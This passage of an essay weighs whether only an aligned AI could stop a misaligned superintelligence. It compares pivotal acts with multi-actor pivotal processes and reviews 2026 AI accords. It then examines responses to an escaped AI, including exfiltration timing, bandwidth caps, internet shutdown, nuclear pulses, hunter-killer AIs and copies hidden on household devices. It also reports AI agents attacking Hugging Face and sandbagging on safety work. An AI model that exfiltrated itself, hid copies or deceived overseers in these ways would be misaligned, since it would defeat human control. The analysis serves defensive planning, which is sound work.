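The plan may also be going out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AIs now can. Inspectors might therefore have to check how people use existing models as well as whether they train new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks could become impossible as AI improves.

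MIRI suggests that countries adopt the agreement in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure channels, warn each other of major training runs and test ways of verifying limits before negotiating binding ones.

### What remains of "only"

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it now. If they are right, humanity can protect itself for a time without an aligned AI of comparable power, and the strong claim is false as a statement about what is possible. It could still be true that only such an AI can protect people if governments fail to act. Whether they will fail is a forecast about politics, and that forecast can influence the outcome. In 2021, after a reminder from the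 researcher Andrew Critch, Yudkowsky acknowledged that people who think cooperation is impossible will not try to cooperate.

The claim that only an aligned AI can stop a misaligned superintelligence is harder to dismiss over the long run, because the halt is meant to end. Scher and colleagues would keep it until superintelligence is safe to build, which might take decades. They suggest that leaders could require a years-long record of solved alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work before ending the halt. Finke (2026) finds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear what conditions should be met before the limits are relaxed. If the agreement began to fail before researchers had solved alignment, leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project finish first and building a superintelligence themselves, and they would then need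 an aligned one as urgently as before.

Alignment alone would not prevent a misaligned superintelligence. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* observes that the leading AI companies do not appear to be planning a pivotal act. If one of them built an aligned AI and sold it as a product, everyone else would still be free to build a misaligned one. Someone would have to stop them, and a government with inspectors might be able to do so even if nobody had built an aligned AI.

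## One actor or many: the dispute over pivotal processes

Under MIRI's draft agreement, governments would do together what Yudkowsky once expected a single team to do with its AI. Critch had argued for dividing the work this way in two 2022 posts. He agreed that humanity needs a change as large as a pivotal act but objected to leaving it to one laboratory, company or AI.

### What the intention does

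Critch's first post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argued that a laboratory does harm just by planning such an act, long before it has an AI that could carry one out. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) restates the argument and proposes an alternative.

A laboratory's plan to burn all the world's GPUs would increase the danger it is supposed to end, because other developers would fear that the laboratory might destroy the world by mistake in the attempt. They would become more desperate to be first, perhaps with a pivotal act of their own, and would have less time to make their AI safe.

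The plan also requires the laboratory to employ developers who are willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders. Critch points out that a chief executive would find such employees unnerving. People who would break the law for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is, and one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

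The first effect depends on rivals finding out. A laboratory could try to keep its intention secret, but it would have to tell the employees who would carry out the act, and Critch thinks it can't trust them. The size of the effect is also uncertain. AI companies already race for profit and prestige, so fear of a rival's pivotal act might not make them much faster. Critch wrote in 2022 that no successful laboratory was planning one, so nobody has been able to observe how competitors would react.

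Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could not stop all its rivals. But he draws the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that if stopping them requires that much dangerous power, people should not encourage any single actor to attempt it.

### An immune system built by many

In the second post, Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome, which is a change that puts humanity on a safer path, from the way people bring it about. Imposing the change through one institution is a pivotal act, while having several states and companies each make part of it is a pivotal process.

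His example is an "AI immune system". It would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure, and would use a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, another might build them, and each country might install its own.

Critch thinks this would be safer because the world would change in pieces instead of all at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because nobody would alarm the others by preparing to remake the world alone, and nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He did not predict that humanity would solve the coordination problems, and he asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough.

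Yudkowsky questioned this assumption in a reply to Critch's post. He asked who would run the world dictatorship that operated the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any sufficient measure would be. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague.

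Other commenters worked through the details. One thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still depend on chemical explosives, so the network would amount to missiles aimed at computers. A false alarm would launch one. Even if each facility set off a false alarm only once in 100,000 years, a network monitoring a million facilities would strike about ten innocent ones a year. It might also have to fire into China or Russia, which could start a war if those countries had not agreed to take part.

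The commenters also disagreed about whether a superhuman hacker could defeat the network. Engineers can make some devices nearly impossible to hack by running code only from memory that nobody can rewrite, accepting very little input, and having three separate computers vote on every result. But software that recognizes a rogue AI would have to interpret data from unsafe machines and accept updates as AIs changed, and both would give an attacker a way in. A rogue AI could also suppress the alarm, fake the signal that an emitter had fired, or move to shielded computers.

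These technical problems would be just as serious if one actor built the immune system, so they count against Critch's example more than against his preference for many actors. Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse is harder to dismiss, because a process that relies on consent has to deal with those who don't give it.

Under MIRI's own later agreement, members could sabotage or bomb a facility in a country that had never signed. The agreement meets Critch's definition of a pivotal process because separate governments would pass the laws, send the inspectors and enforce the limits, but it could still lead to war. Dividing the work among governments changes who may use force and under what rules, but force may still be necessary.

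How much one country's refusal matters depends on the design of the plan. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 70 percent chance of doing their part. A plan that needs all ten succeeds about 3 percent of the time, while a plan that needs any six succeeds 85 percent of the time. A network of emitters is close to the plan that needs all ten, because a rogue AI could move to a country that has none. Control of advanced chips is closer to the plan that needs six. A few countries make the chips and the machines that produce them, so the other countries could refuse to cooperate for years and still be unable to replace that supply.

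### Comparing the odds

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing that approach with the cooperative alternative. Wentworth thought a single actor was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Acting alone could have all the drawbacks Critch describes and still be the better choice if the cooperative plan has almost no chance.

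Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed pivotal processes as an additional option, but he did not want researchers to rule out pivotal acts. He thought most of humanity's hope lay in somebody carrying one out. He argued that if researchers came to see the idea as villainous, they would stop discussing it openly, and a team that needed a pivotal act would have to improvise. As a less destructive alternative to burning GPUs, he suggested using AI to run fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene only where necessary.

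Bensinger also distinguished two meanings of "safer", causing less harm oneself and reducing harm overall. Early in the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration restricted new tests. This reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that waits for many institutions to agree is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but somebody else may cause one in the meantime. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without this wait, so any further delay could be fatal.

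Critch replied to Wentworth that the comparison left out the effects of intentions. A plan's chance of success is only part of its value, because the plan also changes what everyone else does if it fails. Both men could be right if, to use invented numbers, a laboratory acting alone had a 10 percent chance of success and a cooperative process only a 0.1 percent chance, but the laboratory's plan made its rivals more reckless.

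| Chance of catastrophe if the plan fails | Survival if one laboratory plans to act | Survival if many institutions try |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with frightened rivals, 30% without | 55% | 70% |
| 97% with frightened rivals, 95% without | 13% | 5% |

In both rows, the laboratory is a hundred times as likely to succeed. In the first, the process is still better, because humanity has a good chance of surviving without any pivot, and the laboratory's plan reduces that chance. In the second, almost everyone dies unless a plan works, so frightening the rivals adds little risk. Wentworth's comparison is therefore decisive only for people who are already very pessimistic.

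Another participant similarly said that people who think catastrophe is nearly certain tend to favor drastic gambles, while those who are somewhat more hopeful have more to lose from them. Bensinger disagreed with this view of pivotal acts, saying that such an act is more like a specific solution to a specific problem than another gamble.

The two also disagreed about whether many small changes can add up. The other participant objected that the definition of a pivotal act excludes measures such as one with an 80 percent chance of getting another 20 percent of developers each year to take safety seriously. Bensinger expected AGI to be a sudden invention with abilities that earlier systems lack, which would leave little time for such measures to add up. He estimated that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2 to 5 percent chance it would be a pivotal process. The other participant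 gave planned pivotal acts roughly the same chance.

### Taking the chance if it comes

Scott Alexander proposed a middle position in the discussion of Critch's first post. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but thought that a good person who found themselves with an AI able to stop all competing projects should perhaps use it.

Alexander argued that finding oneself in that position shows that powerful AI has arrived, that progress has been fast, and that existing regulation was too weak to prevent it. Someone who had thought a pivotal act unnecessary would therefore have good reason to reconsider. He did not expect his rule to speed up a race, because bad people would seize the opportunity whatever the rule was, and good people would be content to let any other good team go first.

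The last step is doubtful because teams do not agree on who is good. A rival government would treat a company that would act "if the chance arose" much like one that planned to act, because it could not tell when the company would decide the chance had come. The conditional rule does less damage than an open plan, because the company need not recruit people for the job or design its AI around it. But the company would also be attempting a huge operation at short notice and without preparation.

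Alexander thought a team could weigh the risk that its own AI was misaligned against the risk of waiting, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get this wrong systematically. One reason is what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose four teams have equally capable but unsafe AIs, and each team has an independent 15 percent chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. The chance that at least one team makes this mistake and acts is 48 percent. The team that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimated its AI's safety. A team could reduce this risk by asking the others for their judgment first, but then it would no longer be acting alone.

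### Many ordinary contributions

Christiano's June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky went further than Critch's posts. He thought the very idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act was misguided, because the risk can fall a great deal without any single act being pivotal. He expected aligned AIs to help with alignment research and demonstrate the danger, and also to use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively.

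Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. A misaligned AI that appeared today could earn money by writing software that doesn't exist yet and break into computers through unrepaired flaws. If aligned AIs had already written the software and repaired the flaws, it would have to compete for everything it gained. This responds to Yudkowsky's remark that a safe product does nothing to stop a dangerous one, because a safe product that enough people use can leave the dangerous one fewer opportunities. Safe products help less against an AI whose only goal is destruction, since economic competition does not remove the opportunity to release a pathogen.

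Small improvements can greatly reduce the total risk of catastrophe if the annual risk starts low. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in the first year and ordinary work cuts the annual risk by a quarter every year. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then about 34 percent. Without the improvements, it would reach 65 percent after ten years and continue to rise. If the risk started at 50 percent a year, however, the same improvements would leave a 91 percent chance of catastrophe, because most of the danger would come before they had accumulated.

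The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the gradual approach a clearer structure in March 2025, in *AI for AI safety*. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, it strengthens civilization's ability to handle the danger, and the aim is for the second loop to keep up with the first or restrain it. Carlsmith divides that ability into three parts:

- **Safety progress:** learning how to build and use more capable AI safely.
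- **Risk evaluation:** measuring and forecasting how dangerous a system is.
- **Capability restraint:** slowing or stopping development when the risk is too high.

The third part matters most in the dispute over pivotal acts because it stops other people. AI could help inspectors verify an agreement or help governments negotiate one, and people would still decide what to restrict.

The plan depends on what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", in which AIs are capable enough to speed up this work enormously but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He discusses several ways the plan could fail. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad. Misaligned AIs might deliberately do poor work on safety while doing good work on everything else. An AI capable enough to help might already be capable enough to escape. Even without these problems, companies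 might not devote enough computing power or time to safety.

AI may already be in the lower part of this range, at least for technical work, given that agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If the range covers four doublings of capability, AI would cross it in about 14 months at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, but in only about six weeks if progress becomes ten times as fast. AIs might produce a great deal of research in six weeks, but governments could not negotiate a treaty in that time, so any restraint would have to start earlier.

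### Whether governments act on a demonstrated danger

Critch's process and Carlsmith's restraint both depend on governments responding once somebody shows them the danger. Skeptics often point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, usually to learn how it might evolve in nature. The dangers of a pandemic are obvious, few people make money from these experiments, and a ban would have few downsides. The skeptics argue that if governments cannot stop this research, they are unlikely to stop AI.

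In 2011 two teams of scientists announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The US government paused funding for some research of this kind in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later let ten of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review process. Covid then killed millions of people, and many suspected that it had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until new rules were ready, and to end such funding in China and other countries of concern.

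The United States did act, but slowly and only in part. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and it stopped federal funding for the experiments without making them a crime. It could not bind other governments, and the world still has no general ban. A restriction on AI that was equally late and limited would not stop a misaligned superintelligence.

The comparison is imperfect, and the differences favor both sides. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where Covid came from, so it was never clear that gain-of-function research was to blame. An AI that attacked a company and left records would be much stronger evidence of danger. A frontier AI project also needs far more equipment than a virology laboratory, which makes it easier to find. But the US government paid for much of the gain-of-function research and could halt it by withholding grants.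 AI is funded by companies and investors, who have far more money and political influence than virologists.

A single case is also a poor basis for judging governments. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Many governments and companies each made part of the change, so the protocol is close to a pivotal process in Critch's sense. It was easier than a halt on AI would be, because manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals, while no company has an equally profitable substitute for superintelligence.

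### What the promises of 2026 commit anyone to

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave governments a direct demonstration involving AI. By the end of September, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and leading American companies had signed a joint promise at the White House.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. In the one-page accord, the companies endorse "four layers of controls and auditing". These include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding'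 Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026).

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. According to Basu, the terms call for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The accord shows that fierce competitors can reach an agreement within three months of a serious incident, which is modest evidence for Critch's view. But they agreed to watch their own systems more closely, whereas a pivotal process has to stop dangerous projects, including those of people who don't want to stop. Neither Amazon nor the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, signed the accord.

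The agreement between the two governments has a wider reach but even less content. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which are almost identical. The governments will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The announced terms do not define an incident or require either government to report one. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details and says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

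Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats. Agreeing to a duty to do either would be a much larger commitment than opening a telephone line. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note that the two presidents finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement.

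A channel between the American and Chinese governments could still prevent a disaster. If American officials mistook an attack by a Chinese company's AI agents for an act of war, a call from Beijing could correct them. But Beijing would first have to know that the company's agents were responsible, and OpenAI took about a week to learn of its own agents' role in the Hugging Face attack.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is an encouraging but limited precedent, because it did not restrict any weapons. Less than two months later, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but the superpowers did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972. If AI diplomacy moved at the same speed, the first limits would arrive in 2035.

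Outside evaluators could supply some of the information such a channel needs. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has committed to hosting "embedded evaluators" with employee-like access and has begun working with them. They can see unreleased models and internal safety work, which outsiders normally cannot. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can still decide what they may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

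| Measure | Who made the promise | What they promised | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law |
| US–China channel | Two governments | To set up a line for AI incidents and to hold talks | Neither government can compel the other |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | To give outsiders access like that of employees | Anthropic, until a law requires it |

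Amodei has proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of AI development, which would make some of these promises legally binding. Until such a law exists, the measures can help people discover a danger but do not determine what happens next. An evaluator who learned that a model was about to escape could tell the company, the company could tell the White House, and the White House could warn Beijing, but none of them would yet be required to shut the model down.

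## Responding once a misaligned superintelligence exists

If prevention fails and a misaligned superintelligence slips out of human control, people have to remove it before it is too well established. They can succeed only if

time to detect + time to agree + time to act < time the AI needs to become irremovable

An AI is irremovable if people have no survivable way to get rid of it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly distinguishes incidents where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", and plans responses only for the first kind.

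Suppose an AI needs ten days to become impossible to remove. People take two days to notice it, governments take 30 days to agree on a response, and engineers take three days to carry it out. The total is 35 days, and instant detection would only reduce it to 33. If governments had chosen the response a year earlier and needed one day to confirm the facts, the total would be six days, which is soon enough to stop the AI if the response works. But if the AI stayed hidden for seven days instead of two, the total would be 11 days, one day too late.

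Preparation can shorten the agreement stage more than any other. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials would have to argue about the thresholds while the AI was spreading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents with AIs in ordinary use, or several studies that point to the same problem. Such a scale would save time if governments decided beforehand what to do at each level. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when to involve other countries.

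Some authorities have begun to prepare. China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Stopping an escaped AI would also require authority over networks, power supplies and foreign servers.

### An AI inside one company

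An AI still confined to its developer's data centers is the easiest to remove, because the developer can cut the power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls this relatively straightforward and says there are no technological hurdles to imposing restrictions at data centers. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR judged that AI agents inside leading companies in early 2026 could have begun a small unauthorized operation, but that it would probably not have survived an active investigation or a shutdown.

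A superintelligence would be harder to catch, and people might have very little time to stop it. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", in which an AI has become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify. The window starts to close when the AI copies itself elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in about 13 minutes. By comparison, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin shutting down the tests in July 2026.

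No process involving many institutions could detect a threat, agree on a response and act within 13 minutes. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate containment. That would be fast for a government but far too slow to keep the AI from escaping.

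Regulators could prepare in advance, however, by requiring automatic shutdown and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the data center. At 10 gigabytes an hour, copying a one-terabyte model would take about four days, which would give staff time to investigate and call the government. Such a limit is practical for an unreleased model but much harder to impose on one that answers millions of customers. The AI might also persuade an employee to carry a copy out on a drive, or stay where it is and keep its developers' trust. With the tools and authority in place, people could respond in time if they noticed what the AI was doing, but they might well not notice.

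### An AI spread across the internet

Once copies of a misaligned AI run on other people's computers, its developer can no longer shut it down alone. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the AI to particular machines, for example by their internet addresses. Identity checks by cloud companies, financial services and freelance work sites would make it harder for the AI to rent computers, transfer money or find paid work. Governments could also warn the public not to cooperate with it.

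Barnett and colleagues think it might be effectively impossible to track down an AI running on home computers or a botnet, and they are unsure whether people could shut it down at all. They list turning off parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic weapons and releasing cyberweapons on a huge scale as possible last resorts.

The AI's size would help people contain it at first. A 1-terabyte model would fill the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, so full copies would run best in data centers. Governments could find many of these data centers by tracking shipments of AI chips, and the technology to do that is ready. Controlling home computers is much harder, and Barnett and colleagues say that the technology for it doesn't exist even as a working prototype. An AI that was good at research might make smaller versions of itself that could run on home computers.

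People who could not reach the machines might still try to change what the AI reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, found that text planted on web pages could often make AI agents stop a harmful task. But a plain legal warning almost never stopped an agent whose safety training had been removed, and all the planted texts also disrupted harmless agents.

Unprepared governments would have to find the servers, convince their owners in many countries and agree on who pays for the damage, which would probably take weeks at least. If governments prepared, cloud companies could already be legally required to disconnect a customer within hours of an official warning. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, international bodies can also activate their own protocols without waiting for states to reach a consensus. A prepared coalition might therefore beat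 an AI that still needed data centers, but the coalition's chances would fall as the AI moved onto ordinary computers.

### Nuclear pulses, an internet shutdown and hunter AIs

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, assumes that the AI has spread globally, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

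The most violent measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Where the pulse is strongest, at about 50,000 volts per meter, a one-centimeter antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up 50 volts. Large data centers may be especially well shielded. The pulses might do more damage to the power grid, which both the AI and people depend on.

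One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. The emitters in Critch's "AI immune system" would instead aim their pulses at particular equipment.

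Vermeer lists four conditions for the nuclear option to make sense:

- The pulses must damage enough of the equipment the AI uses, which nobody can establish without exploding a weapon.
- The government must have enough suitable warheads and missiles.
- The attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting.
- Other nuclear powers must not retaliate against what would look exactly like a first strike.

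He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If officials knew which data centers the AI was using, they could cut power to those instead.

The purpose of shutting down the global internet would be to stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three shutdown methods, which a government could combine.

| Method | What the government must control | How the AI might get around it |
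|---|---|---|
| Make backbone companies withdraw the routes they announce to other networks | Nearly all the backbone companies, many of them foreign | Set up routes through smaller networks |
| Disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses | 12 organizations, nine of them American | Use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

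Disabling the domain name system's root servers may be the most practical way to shut down the internet, since nine of the twelve organizations that run them are in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Vermeer also notes that people need domain names more than a capable AI does. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but would not stop all of it.

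A shutdown would also disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and military operations, and people would have to coordinate the hunt for the AI without the internet. Vermeer concludes that the internet has too many alternative routes for a shutdown to be fully effective, and that even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it.

He considers specialized AI relatively more promising, though highly speculative. One version is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. They would have to break into systems and adapt faster than the AI could remove them. They would probably do less damage than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, but they would also slow down computers for their rightful owners. People might be unable to remove them afterward, and the rogue AI might find and use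 any off switch the designers built in.

Taking computing power away from a misaligned superintelligence may not be enough to stop it. Suppose it was running 10,000 copies of itself, and "digital vermin", programs released to use up its computing power, took 90 percent of what it had. It could still run 1,000 copies.

The other version is a "hunter-killer" AI, which would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It would need to be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent while staying aligned or under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because a hunter restrained tightly enough for people to trust it might lose. The hunter's main advantage would be legitimate access to whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to fight for scattered machines. That might let the hunter win even if it were somewhat weaker than the rogue AI.

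A hunter-killer AI is a defender AI, and people would have to align and test it before they needed it. They would not have time to start during an emergency that lasts a few weeks. If researchers had not solved alignment by then, governments might release a second misaligned AI in the hope of stopping the first.

Vermeer suggests sending in the specialized AI first, then shutting down the internet to limit whatever survives. Gruetzemacher would cut the misaligned AI off first and hunt it later, because hunting does not immediately deprive it of anything it needs to operate. If a shutdown is feasible, the timing condition favors Gruetzemacher's order, since an AI that is still connected can keep spreading during the hunt. But the specialized AI could not reach the remaining copies over a disabled network, so teams would have to take it to each isolated group of machines.

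### When officials don't know who attacked

All these responses assume that officials know they are fighting an AI. Vermeer and other RAND researchers tested what happens when officials don't know this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which groups of 11 to 14 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

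In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occurred around the world. The participants did not know who was responsible, and their preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
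| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States could not mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely. Participants therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

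The second half was set one week later. The participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. In all four exercises, participants wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

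The government also had no good way to shut down particular kinds of robots or vehicles, and it would have needed help from their manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some participants wanted physical off switches, because an attacker could override software ones. In one exercise, participants realized that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would use to organize the response. All four groups wanted a channel for discussing rogue AI with China, and the two governments agreed to set one up the following year.

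The exercises are better evidence of what officials lack than of who would win. The AI followed a script, so it could not react to the participants' choices, and the organizers revealed the culprit after a week. A real superintelligence might forge evidence that China was responsible, because two governments preparing for war would be unlikely to share information about an AI. Even without such a deception, OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents might have attacked Hugging Face. If an AI needed ten days to make itself impossible to remove, governments that spent a week identifying it would have three days left to agree on a response and carry it out.

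RAND has since run similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in an AI crisis (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Such practice could shorten the agreement stage, especially if the participants are the officials who would have to give the orders.

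### An AI with its own factories

An AI that controls power stations, robots and factories can repair what people destroy. Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. People have the best chance of stopping it if they target something it cannot yet replace, such as its chips.

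Delay at this stage does much more harm if the AI's industry grows quickly. If it doubles every year, six months of negotiations would leave people facing 1.4 times as much industry as when they started. If it doubles every four weeks, they would face about 90 times as much.

Satellites could detect large factories, but governments might have asked the AI to build them, as they do in the scenario AI 2027. Governments would then have to discover that a system they trusted was misaligned, which is harder than finding its buildings. They would also have to agree to destroy an industry their own economies had come to depend on.

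The most severe response Gruetzemacher considers is to shut down power and production over wide areas. Billions of people could lose medical care, food or water, so officials would want to be almost certain that the threat was real. Gathering that much evidence takes time, and the AI could use that time to spread until nothing milder would work. Gruetzemacher suggests that a shutdown might have to begin by default if nobody could reach the people in charge. That would prevent an AI from blocking the shutdown by cutting communications, but an ordinary communications failure might trigger one.

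Food reserves, medical supplies and backup power would make a shutdown less deadly, so officials would be more willing to order one early. These preparations could therefore shorten the agreement stage, even though they do nothing to the AI itself.

A response organized from scratch would almost certainly be too slow to stop an AI with its own factories. A prepared coalition might still stop it if the factories were in a few known places or the AI lacked one thing it needed. Once the AI could meet all its own needs in many places, even a prepared coalition would probably be too late.

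The most useful preparations are therefore those that keep an AI from reaching this position. Gruetzemacher suggests robots whose hardware will not run without cryptographic authorization, and energy systems that people can physically shut down. These protections rely on physical and mathematical limits, so people would not have to outsmart a superintelligence to use them. The AI could still try to persuade whoever held the keys, but each attempt would risk exposing it. The protections would have to be designed by someone other than the AI and cover nearly all the robots and power stations it could use.

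### Copies that survive

Even if people contain the AI in time, they have to find every copy before they reconnect anything. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits itself into pieces and hides them on household devices, along with a small program that follows the news and reassembles the AI once governments are reported to be lifting their restrictions. The AI would run very slowly on such devices, but it would have learned from its first defeat.

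Suppose an AI has hidden 1,000 complete copies of itself, any one of which could restart it. If a search has an independent 99 percent chance of finding each copy, the chance of finding them all is only about 0.004 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, the search would need a 99.99 percent chance of finding each one. Splitting the AI into pieces would make it more fragile, because people could stop it by finding every copy of one essential piece.

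Gruetzemacher sees the hunter-killer as more useful at this stage than during the initial emergency. People can turn off a power station by hand, but they could not search billions of devices for disguised fragments of a superintelligence without very capable software. They would also need to trust that software, since it would decide when the world could safely reconnect.

The alternative is to replace the computers and network equipment, or to restore electricity but leave the networks off indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would accept this unless the damage had already come close to destroying civilization. The AI would probably stay quiet, and people would be very tempted to switch everything back on.

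## The argument as a reason to race to the frontier

A misaligned superintelligence would be so hard to remove that many people want an aligned AI in place before one exists. Some of them go further and conclude that careful developers should hurry. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI.
2. Only an aligned AI of comparable power could stop it.
3. Careful developers are more likely than others to build an aligned one.
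4. So careful developers should reach the frontier, the highest level of AI capability, before anyone else does.

The last step also requires the premise that hurrying does not do more harm than good. A careful developer may become less careful if it hurries, and its rivals may speed up too.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI's founders used a version of this reasoning before the company existed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence, some of which became public through a lawsuit. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a victory for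 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy."

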